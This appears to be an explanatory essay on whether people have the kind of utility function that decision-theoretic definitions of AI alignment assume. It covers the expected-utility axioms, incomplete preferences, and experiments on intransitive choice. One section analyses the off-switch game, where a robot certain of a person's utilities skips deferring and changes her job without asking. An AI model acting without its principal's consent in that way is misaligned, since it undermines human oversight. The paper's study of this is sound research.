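# Whether a Human Principal Has a Utility Function for an AI to Match

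## The definition and the four assumptions it makes about a person

AI alignment is research on making AI systems act as the people they serve would want. The person an AI system acts for is its principal, a term from economics for anyone who hands a task to an agent, as a client does to a lawyer. Researchers define "aligned" in several ways. One family of definitions comes from decision theory, the study of how people choose and how they ought to. These definitions start from the principal's utility function, a rule that gives each option a number so that preferred options get higher numbers. Under the utility-equivalence definition, an AI is aligned when its utility function is equivalent to the principal's.

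The definition is attractive because it turns a vague aim into a comparison between two mathematical objects, about which researchers can prove theorems. But the comparison needs both objects. An engineer who writes a reward function for a robot has supplied one of them. The other exists only if the principal's preferences have a certain shape, which comes down to four assumptions about her:

- Completeness: for any two options, she prefers one or is indifferent between them.
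- Transitivity: if she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C.
- Stability: her preferences stay the same across time, across descriptions of the options and across ways of asking.
- Cardinality: the differences between her utilities carry meaning, as well as their order.

### Where the definition appears

Exact statements of the definition are uncommon. In *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review of 172 papers, McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues note that researchers often use the phrase "value alignment" imprecisely. In *User-agent value alignment*, Shapiro and Schachter (2002) consider a user who delegates to a machine that has a limited range of percepts and actions and a value structure different from the user's. They prove that one can always create conditions under which the user can trust the machine. They present this as a problem of incentives between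 parties who differ, which is a looser requirement than equal utilities.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) builds the demand into its set-up by modelling a human and a robot as players in a game who always receive the same reward. The reward depends on a parameter θ that the human knows and the robot must infer from her behaviour. In one example, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how much she values paperclips relative to staples, so that p paperclips and q staples are worth θp + (1 − θ)q to her. The robot can make ninety of one item or fifty of each. It should make ninety paperclips if θ is above 5/9, ninety staples if θ is below 4/9, and fifty of each in between. If it is unsure of θ, it should act on its mean estimate.

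This small example relies on all four assumptions. The formula gives every bundle of paperclips and staples a value, so the human can compare any two bundles and her preferences cannot be circular. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues define θ as static, so her preferences do not change. Averaging rewards over possible values of θ makes sense only if the sizes of the rewards are meaningful, not just their order.

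In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2021), Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the human a function U that "represents the human's preference over states of the world". They assume that U is continuous and increases with every attribute the human cares about. The robot receives a proxy utility function that covers only some of those attributes. The paper proves that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, it drives every omitted attribute to its minimum, and gives conditions under which the human ends up arbitrarily worse off. "Worse off" here means a lower U, so the result depends on the human having such a function.

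Work that is pessimistic about alignment makes the same presumption. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, call an AI misaligned whenever it acts on a reward function that differs from "the true welfare of relevant humans". They compare reward functions to legal contracts, which can never cover every contingency, and conclude that misspecification is largely unavoidable. They worry mostly about how to write that welfare down. But one reason they give, taken from the study of contracts, is that people may be unable to imagine all possible states of the world or to evaluate the best action in each. If a person cannot evaluate a state, it is doubtful that she has a preference about it to record.

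Other definitions are less strict. *Dave...I can assure you...that it's going to be all right* (2017), a survey on trust in autonomous systems, requires only that the two utilities be equivalent within some tolerance. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) does not use the principal's utility and instead requires the agent to behave in accordance with the user's intentions.

### What a utility function summarizes

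Suppose a woman asks an AI assistant to rent her a flat. She prefers a central flat to a large one far from her work, and the large one to a cheap one beside a main road. Any three descending numbers, such as 3, 2, 1 or 100, 2, 1, can represent this ranking. This kind of utility is called ordinal because only the order of the numbers matters. With a finite list of options, such numbers exist as long as her preferences are complete and transitive.

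The woman need not have these numbers in her head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* acknowledge that a utility function derived from someone's preferences need not represent her actual desires, though they lean towards the view that it does, as the best explanation of such orderly preferences. The utility-equivalence definition works even if the function doesn't represent her desires, but it does require her preferences to be orderly.

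Take completeness first. Suppose the woman cannot rank the central flat against the large one. She is not indifferent either, because then a small cut in the rent of the large flat would settle the matter, and it does not. This is incomparability. Now try to give the two flats numbers. The first number must be higher than the second, lower, or equal to it, and each of these misreports her. Both flats still beat the cheap one, so part of her preference fits a utility function and part does not. (Some theorists respond by using a set of utility functions in place of one.)

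If transitivity fails, the problem is worse. Suppose she prefers the central flat to the large one for the commute, the large one to the cheap one for the quiet, and the cheap one to the central one for the rent. The number for the central flat would then have to be greater than itself. The assistant would also have no best flat to rent, since she would prefer another flat to whichever one it picked.

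When stability fails, the principal has more than one utility function. On Monday the assistant lists the flats by commuting time and she puts the central one first. On Thursday it lists them by floor area and she puts the large one first. She has a utility function each day, but the definition refers to "the" utility function, so it would have to specify the date and how the options were presented. Some recent work stops treating values as fixed for similar reasons. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) models values as vectors that move over time, and *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (2025) argues that alignment should move beyond static and singular conceptions of values. An AI could still have a utility function to match as values change, provided that the principal has one utility function at each moment.

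### From a ranking to a cardinal utility

Even if the woman passes on all three counts, her ranking may not be enough for the assistant to decide what to do. The landlord of the large flat wants an answer today. The central flat has other applicants, and if the assistant holds out for it and fails, only the cheap flat will remain. Whether the gamble is worthwhile depends on how much worse the large flat is for her than the central one, which a ranking doesn't show.

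In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem that supplies it. They considered preferences between lotteries, where a lottery yields each of several outcomes with a known probability, and set out four axioms. The first two are completeness and transitivity, applied to lotteries. Continuity requires that if a person prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence requires that her preference between two lotteries does not change when both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. If her preferences obey all four, there is a function u such that she weakly prefers lottery L to lottery M (prefers it or is indifferent) exactly when

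p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ),

where L gives outcome xᵢ with probability pᵢ and M gives it with probability qᵢ. In words, she acts as if she maximizes expected utility. The converse also holds: anyone who maximizes the expected value of some u obeys the axioms.

For three outcomes, one question is enough to find u. We can set the utility of the central flat at 1 and that of the cheap flat at 0, then ask the woman what chance p of getting the central flat, with the cheap flat as the alternative, would be exactly as good to her as getting the large flat for certain. If she answers 80%, the large flat has utility 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the assistant should hold out for the central flat only if its chance of success is above 80%. Someone with the same ranking who answered 20% would want it to hold out whenever that chance was above 20%.

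The choice of 1 and 0 was arbitrary. The theorem fixes u only up to a positive affine transformation, so we can multiply all the values by a positive constant and add another constant. If the cheap flat gets 20 and the central one 100, the large flat gets 84. The gap between the large and central flats is still a quarter of the gap between the cheap and large ones, and that ratio is the meaningful part of a cardinal utility. Given her answer, the independence axiom also implies that a 50% chance of the large flat is as good to her as a 40% chance of the central one, if she gets the cheap flat otherwise. Experimenters can test such predictions, and people's choices often contradict them.

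People dispute what the 0.8 measures. The number comes from a question about risk, and a cautious person will give a high answer for that reason alone, so it doesn't show that the large flat gives her 80% of the satisfaction of the central one. Quiggin (2002), in *Expected utility*, reports that Leonard Savage warned against confusing this utility with the older notion of utility without risk, and that Kenneth Arrow called cardinal utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". On that view, an AI that matches the woman's von Neumann–Morgenstern utility has matched her choices among gambles but learned nothing further about how much she likes each flat.

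The theorem also gives "equivalent" an exact meaning. *ARCANE* (2025), a framework in which one AI manager coordinates several AI workers, requires only that the system's utility be ordinally equivalent to the stakeholder's. That is enough when the system chooses among outcomes that are certain, because both functions then have the same maximum, but it is not enough under uncertainty. Squaring the woman's three utilities gives 1, 0.64 and 0, which keeps their order. If the central flat has a 70% chance of coming through, taking the large flat has the higher expected utility on her own scale, but the gamble has the higher expected utility on the squared scale.

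Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, therefore use the stricter standard. They call a principal and an agent perfectly aligned only if the two have identical preferences over probability distributions of outcomes, which happens exactly when one utility function is a positive affine transformation of the other. To measure partial alignment, they shift and rescale both functions to a common standard, take the size of the difference between them, and subtract half of it from 1, so that identical preferences score 1 and opposite preferences score 0. The method allows several ways of rescaling. If the shift uses the mean and the scale uses Euclidean length, a woman with utilities 1, 0.8 and 0 and an assistant with 1, 0.2 and 0 score about 0.67, although they rank the flats identically.

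A score below 1 matters more in some uses than in others. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) finds that a principal needs near-perfect alignment to delegate every possible decision to an agent with different values.

### Whether people do, and whether they ought to

The theorem applies to anyone whose preferences obey the axioms, but it does not show that anybody's do. The claim that people maximize expected utility belongs to descriptive decision theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes this from normative theory, which studies the choices people ought to make. Experiments can refute the claim that people maximize expected utility, but they cannot by themselves refute the claim that people ought to, since people may fail to choose as they should.

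The normative claim is also disputed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls even completeness and transitivity contentious as an account of rational preference. The encyclopedia's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists four challenges to expected utility: infinite value, incommensurable goods, imprecise probabilities and risk aversion. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies this criticism to AI and rejects preferences as the alignment target altogether.

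The utility-equivalence definition needs the descriptive claim if its target is the person as she is. If only the normative claim holds, the target becomes the utility function she would have if she corrected herself, and someone must decide how to make the correction. For example, the woman whose preferences run in a circle can fix them by reversing any one of the three. Each fix gives her a perfectly rational ranking, but with a different flat at the top.

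### Noise

So far we have assumed that we know the woman's preferences. In practice an AI or an experimenter has only her answers, and people often answer the same question differently. Suppose the assistant asks her many times over some months to choose between the central flat and the large one, and she picks the central one 73% of the time. A single reversal shows little, because she may have been tired or misread the question. Variation that doesn't reflect a change of preference is noise, and there are two common ways to model it.

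The first gives her one fixed utility function and treats the minority answers as errors. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe a version common in machine learning, the "noisily expert" human, who picks each option with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility. For two options whose utilities differ by d, she picks the better one with probability 1/(1 + e^(−βd)), where β measures her reliability, so she makes fewer errors as d grows. With utilities 1, 0.8 and 0 and β = 5, she picks the central flat over the large one 73% of the time and the large one over the cheap one 98% of the time.

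In the second model she has several preference orders, and the one that determines her answer varies with the occasion. On 73% of days she ranks the flats central, large, cheap, and on the rest large, central, cheap. This reproduces the 73% exactly. The error model predicts that she will occasionally choose the cheap flat, which this mixture rules out, but it would take a great many questions to detect the difference.

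Larger patterns of choice can distinguish the two models. Under the error model, she chooses the better flat most of the time in any comparison, so her majority choices cannot form a circle. Under a mixture they can, even though every ranking in it is transitive. If she ranks the flats central-large-cheap, large-cheap-central and cheap-central-large on a third of days each, she chooses central over large, large over cheap and cheap over central, each two-thirds of the time. Any single ranking can satisfy at most two of those three comparisons, so under a mixture the three frequencies cannot add up to more than 2. A person who exceeds that limit fits neither model.

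The choice between the models changes what an aligned assistant would do. Suppose the woman asks for the large flat today. If her minority answers are errors, an assistant that matches her utility function has reason to question the request. If she has several preference orders, the request expresses a real preference, and the assistant would be wrong to override it with her average.

More data will not always decide such questions. *humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* considers an observer who knows everything a person would ever do and wants to split this behaviour into a reward function and a decision procedure that acts on it. Many pairs fit equally well. One has her perfectly maximize a reward that gives 1 to whatever she does and 0 to everything else. Another reverses both her supposed true reward and her decision procedure, so that she always pursues the opposite of what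 she wants. Preferring simple explanations does not help either, because the post proves that each of these rival pairs is simpler than the true one or more complex by at most a fixed constant.

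## Representing incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions

Noise does not explain every difficult choice, and some philosophers hold that certain pairs of options are incomparable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Ruth Chang distinguishes them. If some options are incomparable, even a perfectly consistent principal may have no single utility function for an AI to match.

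### The small-improvement argument

Suppose a woman has two job offers, a teaching post (T) and a post at a law firm (L), and thinks neither is better than the other. Now suppose the law firm raises its salary offer by €500 a year, making a new offer, L+. She prefers L+ to L, since it is the same job with more money. If T and L were equally good to her, she would also prefer L+ to T, because whatever is better than one of two equally good things is also better than the other. But she does not prefer L+ to T, so for her T is neither better than L, nor worse, nor equally good.

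Raz and Chang both use this small-improvement argument, and Chang's examples include careers, such as one in accounting, that are hard to compare with a very different one. As with the flats, no single set of numbers can represent the woman's attitude, but two sets can:

| Job | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| T (teaching) | 10 | 5 |
| L (law firm) | 5 | 10 |
| L+ (law firm, €500 more) | 6 | 11 |

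The first function might reflect how much she likes children and long holidays, and the second how much she likes money and argument. Suppose she prefers one job to another exactly when both functions rank it higher. Then she prefers L+ to L, but has no preference between T and either version of the law job, because the two functions rank T and the law job in opposite orders.

Unlike Raz, Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, denies that options are incomparable whenever none of the three usual relations holds between them. Her argument starts with a teaching job so bad that it is plainly worse than L, then improves it in tiny steps until it becomes T. If a tiny step cannot turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, T and L must be comparable too. Chang concludes that they stand in a fourth relation, parity. This makes little difference to the utility-equivalence definition,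 because one number can only be greater than, less than or equal to another, which leaves no way to represent parity.

### Vagueness, ignorance and poor discrimination

The usual reply is that "better than" is vague. Espinoza (2008), in *The small improvement argument*, objects that the argument cannot distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy. In a later chapter, Chang concedes that the argument alone is consistent with vagueness, but she offers a separate reason to reject that explanation. When it is vague whether a man with thinning hair is bald, stipulating a number of hairs settles the question. But if the woman stipulates that T counts as the better job, she still has to work out how the two jobs compare.

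Other philosophers think that vague words have sharp boundaries which nobody can know. On their view, the woman may well have a ranking of T and L without knowing what it is. Whether this is plausible depends partly on what we mean by a preference. In *Reasons and Means to Model Preferences as Incomplete*, Cailloux and Destercke (2017) say that someone has a preference between two options only if she feels an attraction to one, or an equal attraction to both, that persists over a reasonable time and through irrelevant changes of context. That definition rules out a hidden ranking. It also turns many failures of stability into failures of completeness, because a person whose choice depends on the wording of the question has no preference between the options.

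A third possibility is that she has one utility function but cannot detect small differences in it. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, model this by assuming that she ranks two options only if their utilities differ by more than a fixed amount σ. Such a person can also pass the small-improvement test, if T is within σ of both L and L+ but L and L+ differ by more than σ. However, if T is within σ of L, any improvement to L of more than 2σ must make her prefer it to T. So if €500 is the smallest raise she notices, and her utility rises in proportion to pay, three such raises should lead her to choose the law job. With the two functions in the table, where each raise adds 1 to both scores, she remains undecided after five raises and takes the law job at the sixth. Counting raises is not a conclusive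 test, since she may be better at noticing a difference in pay than a difference between teaching and law.

An AI should act differently under each of these explanations. If the woman has a ranking but does not know it, more questions or a trial week in a classroom might reveal it. If she has none, further questions can only lead her to make one up.

### Dropping completeness from the theorem

The founders of expected utility theory doubted completeness too. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, quote von Neumann and Morgenstern calling it "very dubious" that the axiom is an appropriate idealization. They also quote the game theorist Robert Aumann, who thought all the axioms were implausible as descriptions but found only completeness "hard to accept even from the normative viewpoint".

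*Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (Aumann, 1962) develops a theory parallel to von Neumann and Morgenstern's without assuming completeness. It uses a single utility function that gives one lottery a higher expected value than another whenever the person prefers it, but a higher expected value need not mean that the person has a preference. In the job example, either column of the table would serve as such a function, since both rank L+ above L. The columns also rank T and L+ in opposite orders, although the woman has no preference between them. An AI that received only one column could not tell which of its rankings were hers. Aumann (1964) reported that one of the 1962 theorems was false as stated, but that it holds if a finite number of linear functions define the preference or if the continuity assumption is stronger.

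A representation that works in both directions requires a set. Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that if a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the other standard axioms, there is a set U of utility functions such that she finds lottery P at least as good as lottery Q exactly when

p₁u(x₁) + … + pₙu(xₙ) ≥ q₁u(x₁) + … + qₙu(xₙ) for every u in U,

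with pᵢ and qᵢ the probabilities of outcome xᵢ, as before. If U contains one function, this is the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem again. The proof covers any finite list of outcomes, and infinite ones that form what mathematicians call a compact metric space.

The form of the continuity axiom matters more than it does when preferences are complete. Dubra and colleagues assumed a strong form, under which if two sequences of lotteries converge and each lottery in the first is at least as good as its counterpart in the second, then the first limit is at least as good as the second. They asked whether a weaker condition, which considers only mixtures of given lotteries, would be enough. McCarthy and colleagues show that it is enough when there are finitely many outcomes, but may not be when there are infinitely many.

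The woman's preferences don't determine U completely. We can shift and rescale any function in U, as with a single utility function. We can also add to U any weighted average of its members, since if two functions both rank P above Q, so does their average. Apart from such changes (and limits of them), the set is unique. Because we can rescale each function separately, her preferences don't make a 10 in the first column of the table equal to a 10 in the second. So there is no answer to whether she loses more by the first function than she gains by the second.

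The theorem does not specify what the functions stand for. *Expected multi-utility representations of preferences over lotteries* (2022) suggests that the person may be unsure about her future tastes or attitudes to risk, or that the "person" is a group whose members each have a utility function. The paper also drops transitivity, in the spirit of earlier work on coalitions by Hara, Ok and Riella, who replace the set with a collection of sets. One option is then at least as good as another if every function in at least one of the sets ranks it so. If there are three functions and any two form a coalition, the resulting preference is majority rule, which can rank A above B, B above C, and C above A. A single set U cannot produce such a cycle, so it helps only with a principal whose preferences, though incomplete, contain no cycles.

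### Incomplete beliefs

Instead of being torn about what she wants, the woman might be unable to put a probability on getting it. In the 1980s the economist Truman Bewley represented such a person by one utility function and a set of probability distributions. She prefers one act to another only if it has the higher expected utility under every distribution in the set.

Suppose the principal has an offer from a start-up, which she values at 10 if the firm survives and 0 if it folds, and she thinks its chance of survival is between 40% and 70%. The offer's expected utility is then between 4 and 7. She would choose it over a job worth 3 and turn it down for a job worth 8, but she cannot rank it against a job worth 5, even if that job paid slightly more. Her answers fit the small-improvement pattern, so we cannot tell from the pattern alone whether her tastes or her beliefs are incomplete.

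Galaabaatar and Karni combined the two. In their representation, she has a set of pairs, each a probability and a utility function, and prefers one act to another when its expected utility is higher under every pair. In Bewley's case, every pair has the same utility function, and the lotteries of Dubra and colleagues correspond to the case where every pair has the same probability. *Certainty Equivalent and Utility Indifference Pricing for Incomplete Preferences* (2019) uses a version in which every probability combines with every utility function, so someone with two of each compares acts on four expected utilities.

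It would help an AI to know which kind of incompleteness it faces. It can look into the start-up's finances and narrow the range of 40% to 70%, but that research won't reveal whether she wants to teach. But the two kinds may be hard to separate. Nau, in *The shape of incomplete preferences* (2006), shows that without assuming completeness, or that an outcome is worth the same in every state of the world, the axioms yield only probabilities paired with utilities that vary by state. An observer can then raise the probability of a state, shrink the utilities in it to compensate, and predict the same choices.

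### What an AI could do with a set

The utility-equivalence definition extends easily to sets of functions. An AI matches its principal if its set represents the same preferences as hers. But an AI has to act, and a matching set does not always determine what it should do. For example, an assistant that the woman authorizes to accept or decline offers for her could apply any of these five rules to the two functions in the table.

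| Rule | If she now holds L | If she now holds T | What the designer must add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act only on unanimity: pick an option that every function ranks at least as high as all others | No choice | No choice | What happens when there is no choice |
| Keep the status quo unless every function favours a change | Move to L+ | Stay with T | What counts as the status quo |
| Pick any undominated option, that is, one that no other option beats on every function | T or L+ | T or L+ | A way to pick between them |
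| Maximize the worst case: pick the option whose lowest score is highest | L+ | L+ | A common scale for the functions |
| Ask her | Her answer | Her answer | When to ask, and how to interpret the answer |

Her only preference among these three jobs is for L+ over L. None of the rules violates it, but they lead to different jobs. The status-quo rule, which Bewley favoured and called inertia, makes her future depend on where she works now. Sometimes the status quo is unclear. If her contract at the law firm ends in June, the default could be either the law firm or unemployment.

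The worst-case rule has a deeper problem. It picks L+ in the table because L+ has a lowest score of 6, while T and L have 5. Now add 10 to every number in the second column. This changes none of her preferences, but T now has the highest lowest score, at 10, and the assistant sends her to teach. To apply the rule a designer must decide how the two functions line up, and her preferences contain no information about that. (Models of choice under unknown probabilities also use a worst-case rule, but they vary only the probabilities and keep one utility function, so the problem does not arise there.)

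Benavoli and colleagues distinguish two versions of "undominated". The first permits any option that no single rival beats on every function. The second permits only options that come first on at least one function. Suppose she gets a third offer, a council job that scores 8.5 on both functions. The first version allows it because no other job beats it on both. The second forbids it because T is best on one function and L+ on the other. But we can add to the set a weighted average of the two functions, with 60% of the weight on the first, without changing any of her preferences. T and L+ both score 8 on this average and the council job scores 8.5, so the second version now allows it. For the second version to depend only on her preferences, the set must include all such averages.

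Repeated choices also cause trouble. An assistant that may pick any undominated option could swap L+ for T one month and T for L the next, leaving her with a job she likes less than the one she started with. This is the money pump argument against incomplete preferences. Whether it shows that such preferences are irrational is left to the later discussion of whether people treat their inconsistencies as mistakes.

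Asking seems the most respectful rule, and it is also the most useful when the set represents the assistant's ignorance. Cailloux and Destercke describe methods that start with every model of a person's preferences consistent with what she has said, and treat one option as "necessarily" preferred to another if every model ranks it higher. Each new answer eliminates some models. The same formula applies to a person who is torn, but her answers mean something different. If the woman is torn between T and L and says "T, I suppose", an assistant that takes this as her ranking will discard the second function. It may then turn down a better law job next year without consulting her.

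She may also have preferences about the rules themselves. Most people would probably want to choose their own job but would not mind an assistant picking the brand of paper. A designer can include these preferences by describing the options more finely, so that "T, chosen by me" and "T, chosen by the assistant" become separate outcomes. But her preferences over those outcomes may be incomplete too, for instance if she cannot decide whether the time saved is worth the loss of control. The assistant then again needs a rule that does not come from her preferences.

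### Whether safety requires incomplete preferences

Benavoli and colleagues (December 2025) argue that an AI must represent incomplete preferences if it is to remain under human supervision. They recast the "off-switch game" of Hadfield-Menell and others as a signalling game, in which one player knows something that the other has to infer from a message. The human knows her own utilities, and her message is a set of choices she has made, from which the robot estimates those utilities. The robot then has a new act to propose. It can carry out the act at once, do nothing and keep the status quo, or defer to her, in which case she either lets it go ahead or switches it off. As in the paperclip example, the robot's payoff is her true utility.

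The analysis begins with a human who has a single utility function. If she never makes mistakes and the robot is unsure of her utilities, deferring to her is always optimal. Suppose the status quo is worth 5 to her and the robot thinks its proposal is equally likely to be worth 6 or 2. Acting at once has an expected value of 4 and doing nothing has 5, but deferring has 5.5, because she will block the proposal if it is bad. If she makes random errors and the robot is certain of her utilities, deferring is never optimal. Suppose the robot is certain the proposal is worth 6, but her errors mean she approves it only 76% of the time. Deferring is then worth 5.76, so the robot acts without her. In 1,000 simulated games, each with a message of 30 noisy choices, a robot that kept only a single best estimate of her utilities never deferred, while robots that tracked their uncertainty sometimes did.

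Incomplete preferences affect the choices in the message. Benavoli and colleagues consider a human with two utility functions who has to pick one option every time, even when the functions conflict. They assume that she averages the two with weights that vary a little from one occasion to the next. Suppose she gives the two functions in the table equal weight on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. She will then choose L+ over L every time, since both functions favour it, but will choose T over L+ whenever the weight on the first function exceeds 0.6, which happens about 16% of the time. These choices of T are not errors, but a robot that assumes a single utility function will infer that she values L+ at 8.5 and T at 7.5 and errs 16% of the time. If it is also certain of this estimate, it will move her to L+ without asking.

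They propose letting her answer that two options are incomparable and having the robot learn both functions. In one demonstration, they recover two hidden functions from 100 choices among 60 options, made by a simulated human who could select more than one option per choice. The method recovers each function only up to an increasing transformation, and the worst-case rule needs more information than that. They then prove that if she makes no errors, no other action dominates deferring, even when the robot is certain of her utilities.

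"Not dominated" is weaker than "optimal", and the safety of the result depends on the difference. Suppose she holds T and the robot proposes L+. If the robot defers, she keeps T and gets 10 and 5, because the model assumes that she sticks with the status quo unless the proposal is better on both functions. If the robot moves her at once, she gets 6 and 11. Neither outcome dominates the other, so a robot free to pick any undominated action may move her without asking. Benavoli and colleagues avoid this by stipulating that the robot takes no action when its options are incomparable. This is the status-quo rule, which does not follow from her preferences.

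The result also requires that the human make no ordinary errors. If she does make them and the robot is certain of her utilities, another action always dominates deferring, however many utility functions the robot has learned. If the robot is uncertain, the outcome depends on the case. Real people make errors as well as being torn, so representing incompleteness does not by itself keep the robot under supervision. The paper also does not rule out that a suitably uncertain robot with a single-function model would defer often enough. If each message burdens the human even slightly, a robot that is certain of her utilities never defers, even if she makes no errors.

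The title's "non-Archimedean utilities" concern a separate problem, a robot that must obey a shutdown command however much it would gain by continuing. A fixed bonus for obedience fails if enough tasks are at stake, so Benavoli and colleagues rank obedience strictly above any amount of task success. This violates the continuity axiom but does not require giving up completeness.

They concede a further objection from Garber and others, that the guarantees assume the robot and the human have the same beliefs about the world. If the robot thinks the start-up will probably survive and the woman thinks it will probably fold, they can choose differently even if the robot has learned her tastes perfectly. The paper leaves that case to future work.

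## Experiments on whether preferences run in circles

Neither a single utility function nor a set of them can represent a principal whose preferences form a circle, but it is hard to find out whether real people have such preferences. People misread questions and change their minds, and either can make their answers circular when their preferences are not. Most of the dispute over the experiments is about how to tell circular preferences from these other causes of circular answers.

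### Tversky's gambles

In the 1950s and early 1960s, several experimenters looked for circles in people's preferences and found no significant ones. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, tried to construct options that would produce them. He imagined an employer who cares far more about intelligence than experience, but knows that IQ scores are not perfectly reliable. If two candidates' scores differ by three points or less, she treats them as equally bright and takes the more experienced one. Otherwise she takes the brighter one. Suppose Ada has an IQ of 120 and six years of experience, Ben has 123 and four years, and Cleo has 126 and two years. The employer prefers Ada to Ben and Ben to Cleo for their experience, but Cleo to Ada for her intelligence, so her preferences form a circle even though each decision looks reasonable by itself.

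Tversky's main experiment used five gambles, each with one possible prize and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Average payout |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

Participants saw each prize as a number but each chance of winning only as the black part of a disc, so neighbouring gambles looked almost equally likely to win. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the larger prize when they compared neighbours, but to take the better chance when they compared a with e. Anyone who does this has preferences that run in a circle somewhere among the gambles from a to e.

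Eighteen Harvard students came to a preliminary session, and Tversky kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions he showed each student all ten possible pairs 20 times, mixed with irrelevant gambles so that they would not remember their earlier answers. Because people don't always answer the same question the same way, he counted a person as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time. Transitivity then requires that if she chooses x over y at least half the time and y over z at least half the time, she chooses x over z at least half the time. This condition is called weak stochastic transitivity.

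One participant chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but chose a over e only 15% of the time. Six of the eight participants violated the condition, always in the direction Tversky had predicted, and the violation was statistically significant at the 5% level for five of them. Another participant explained that he took the higher payoff when two gambles were close and the higher probability when they were far apart. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

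In a second experiment, 15 students, selected from 36 in a similar way, chose between imaginary college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. Their choices violated weak stochastic transitivity in about 31% of the triples of applicants. Tversky expected chance variation to produce apparent violations in 20% of triples even if the students satisfied it.

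Because of the screening, these results cannot show how common circles are, and Tversky did not claim that they could. He asked only whether an experimenter could produce circles reliably, and under what conditions. Of 36 other students, 13 met the criterion for circles with the gambles in the table, but only 6 did when he widened the gaps between the chances of winning.

Tversky's statistics were also faulty. He compared each participant's results with the chi-square distribution, which generally does not apply when a hypothesis consists of inequalities ("at least half") and the data fall outside them. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne repeated the analysis with the correct distribution and found that only one of the violations was significant. In *Transitivity of Preferences* (2011), Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober counted 110 later works that cited Tversky as having demonstrated violations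 of transitivity or of rational choice, and fewer than ten that acknowledged the correction. In 2005, however, Myung, Karabatsos and Iverson compared several models by Bayesian methods and again favoured Tversky's conclusion, though Regenwetter and colleagues object that the comparison left out the kind of model they think most plausible.

### A different ranking on different days

Regenwetter and colleagues have a more basic objection, which would stand even if all of Tversky's violations were significant. They describe a doctoral student, Jim, who meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice of two places. She picks the alumni center over the library in 20 of 30 cases, the library over the coffee shop in 20 of 30, and the coffee shop over the alumni center in 20 of 30. Jim concludes that she is irrational. She explains that she always picks the place nearer to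 where she has just taught, and that she teaches in a different building on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. On each day she ranks the three places by distance, so her preferences on that day cannot run in a circle.

Like the flat-hunter in the first section, Jim's adviser has a transitive ranking every day, and only her majority choices form a circle. Tversky tested for circles in majority choices, so his test could not show that a person's ranking was circular on any given day.

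Another student, Bob, has an adviser who chooses the alumni center over the library 90% of the time, the library over the coffee shop 90% of the time, and the alumni center over the coffee shop 70% of the time. Bob's adviser satisfies weak stochastic transitivity, but no mixture of rankings can produce these numbers. He prefers the library to the alumni center on at most 10% of occasions, and the coffee shop to the library on at most another 10%. On the remaining 80% or more he ranks the alumni center above the library and the library above the coffee shop, so he should choose the alumni center over the coffee shop at least 80% of the time. This is the limit on mixtures from the first section. Its usual form is the triangle inequality,

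P(x over y) + P(y over z) − P(x over z) ≤ 1,

for every three options. Jim's adviser scores ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1, which is just allowed, and Bob's scores 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.7 = 1.1.

With five gambles there are 20 of these inequalities, and some mixture of rankings could produce a set of choice frequencies exactly when all 20 hold. Regenwetter and colleagues tested them together, using a method that allows for the problem Iverson and Falmagne had found. In Tversky's data, six of the eight participants violated the inequalities, but only one did so significantly. Regenwetter and colleagues also reanalysed data from more than 20 other studies of humans and animals. Among 107 sets of data that pooled the choices of many people, 12 violated the inequalities and 4 did so significantly, which is about what chance would produce at the 5% level. The clearest exceptions came from a study of birds, in which 4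 of 12 violated the inequalities significantly.

They also repeated Tversky's experiment with 18 unscreened Illinois students. Each student made 818 choices among gambles like Tversky's, gambles with equal average payouts, and gambles for prizes such as sandwiches or film rentals. One student violated the inequalities significantly in both sets of cash gambles, and nobody did in the gambles for other prizes. In 23 of the 54 sets of answers, the frequencies satisfied every inequality exactly. To check that the test could detect violations, Regenwetter and colleagues simulated 1,000 people whose choice probabilities violated the inequalities, and the test detected 76.6% of them.

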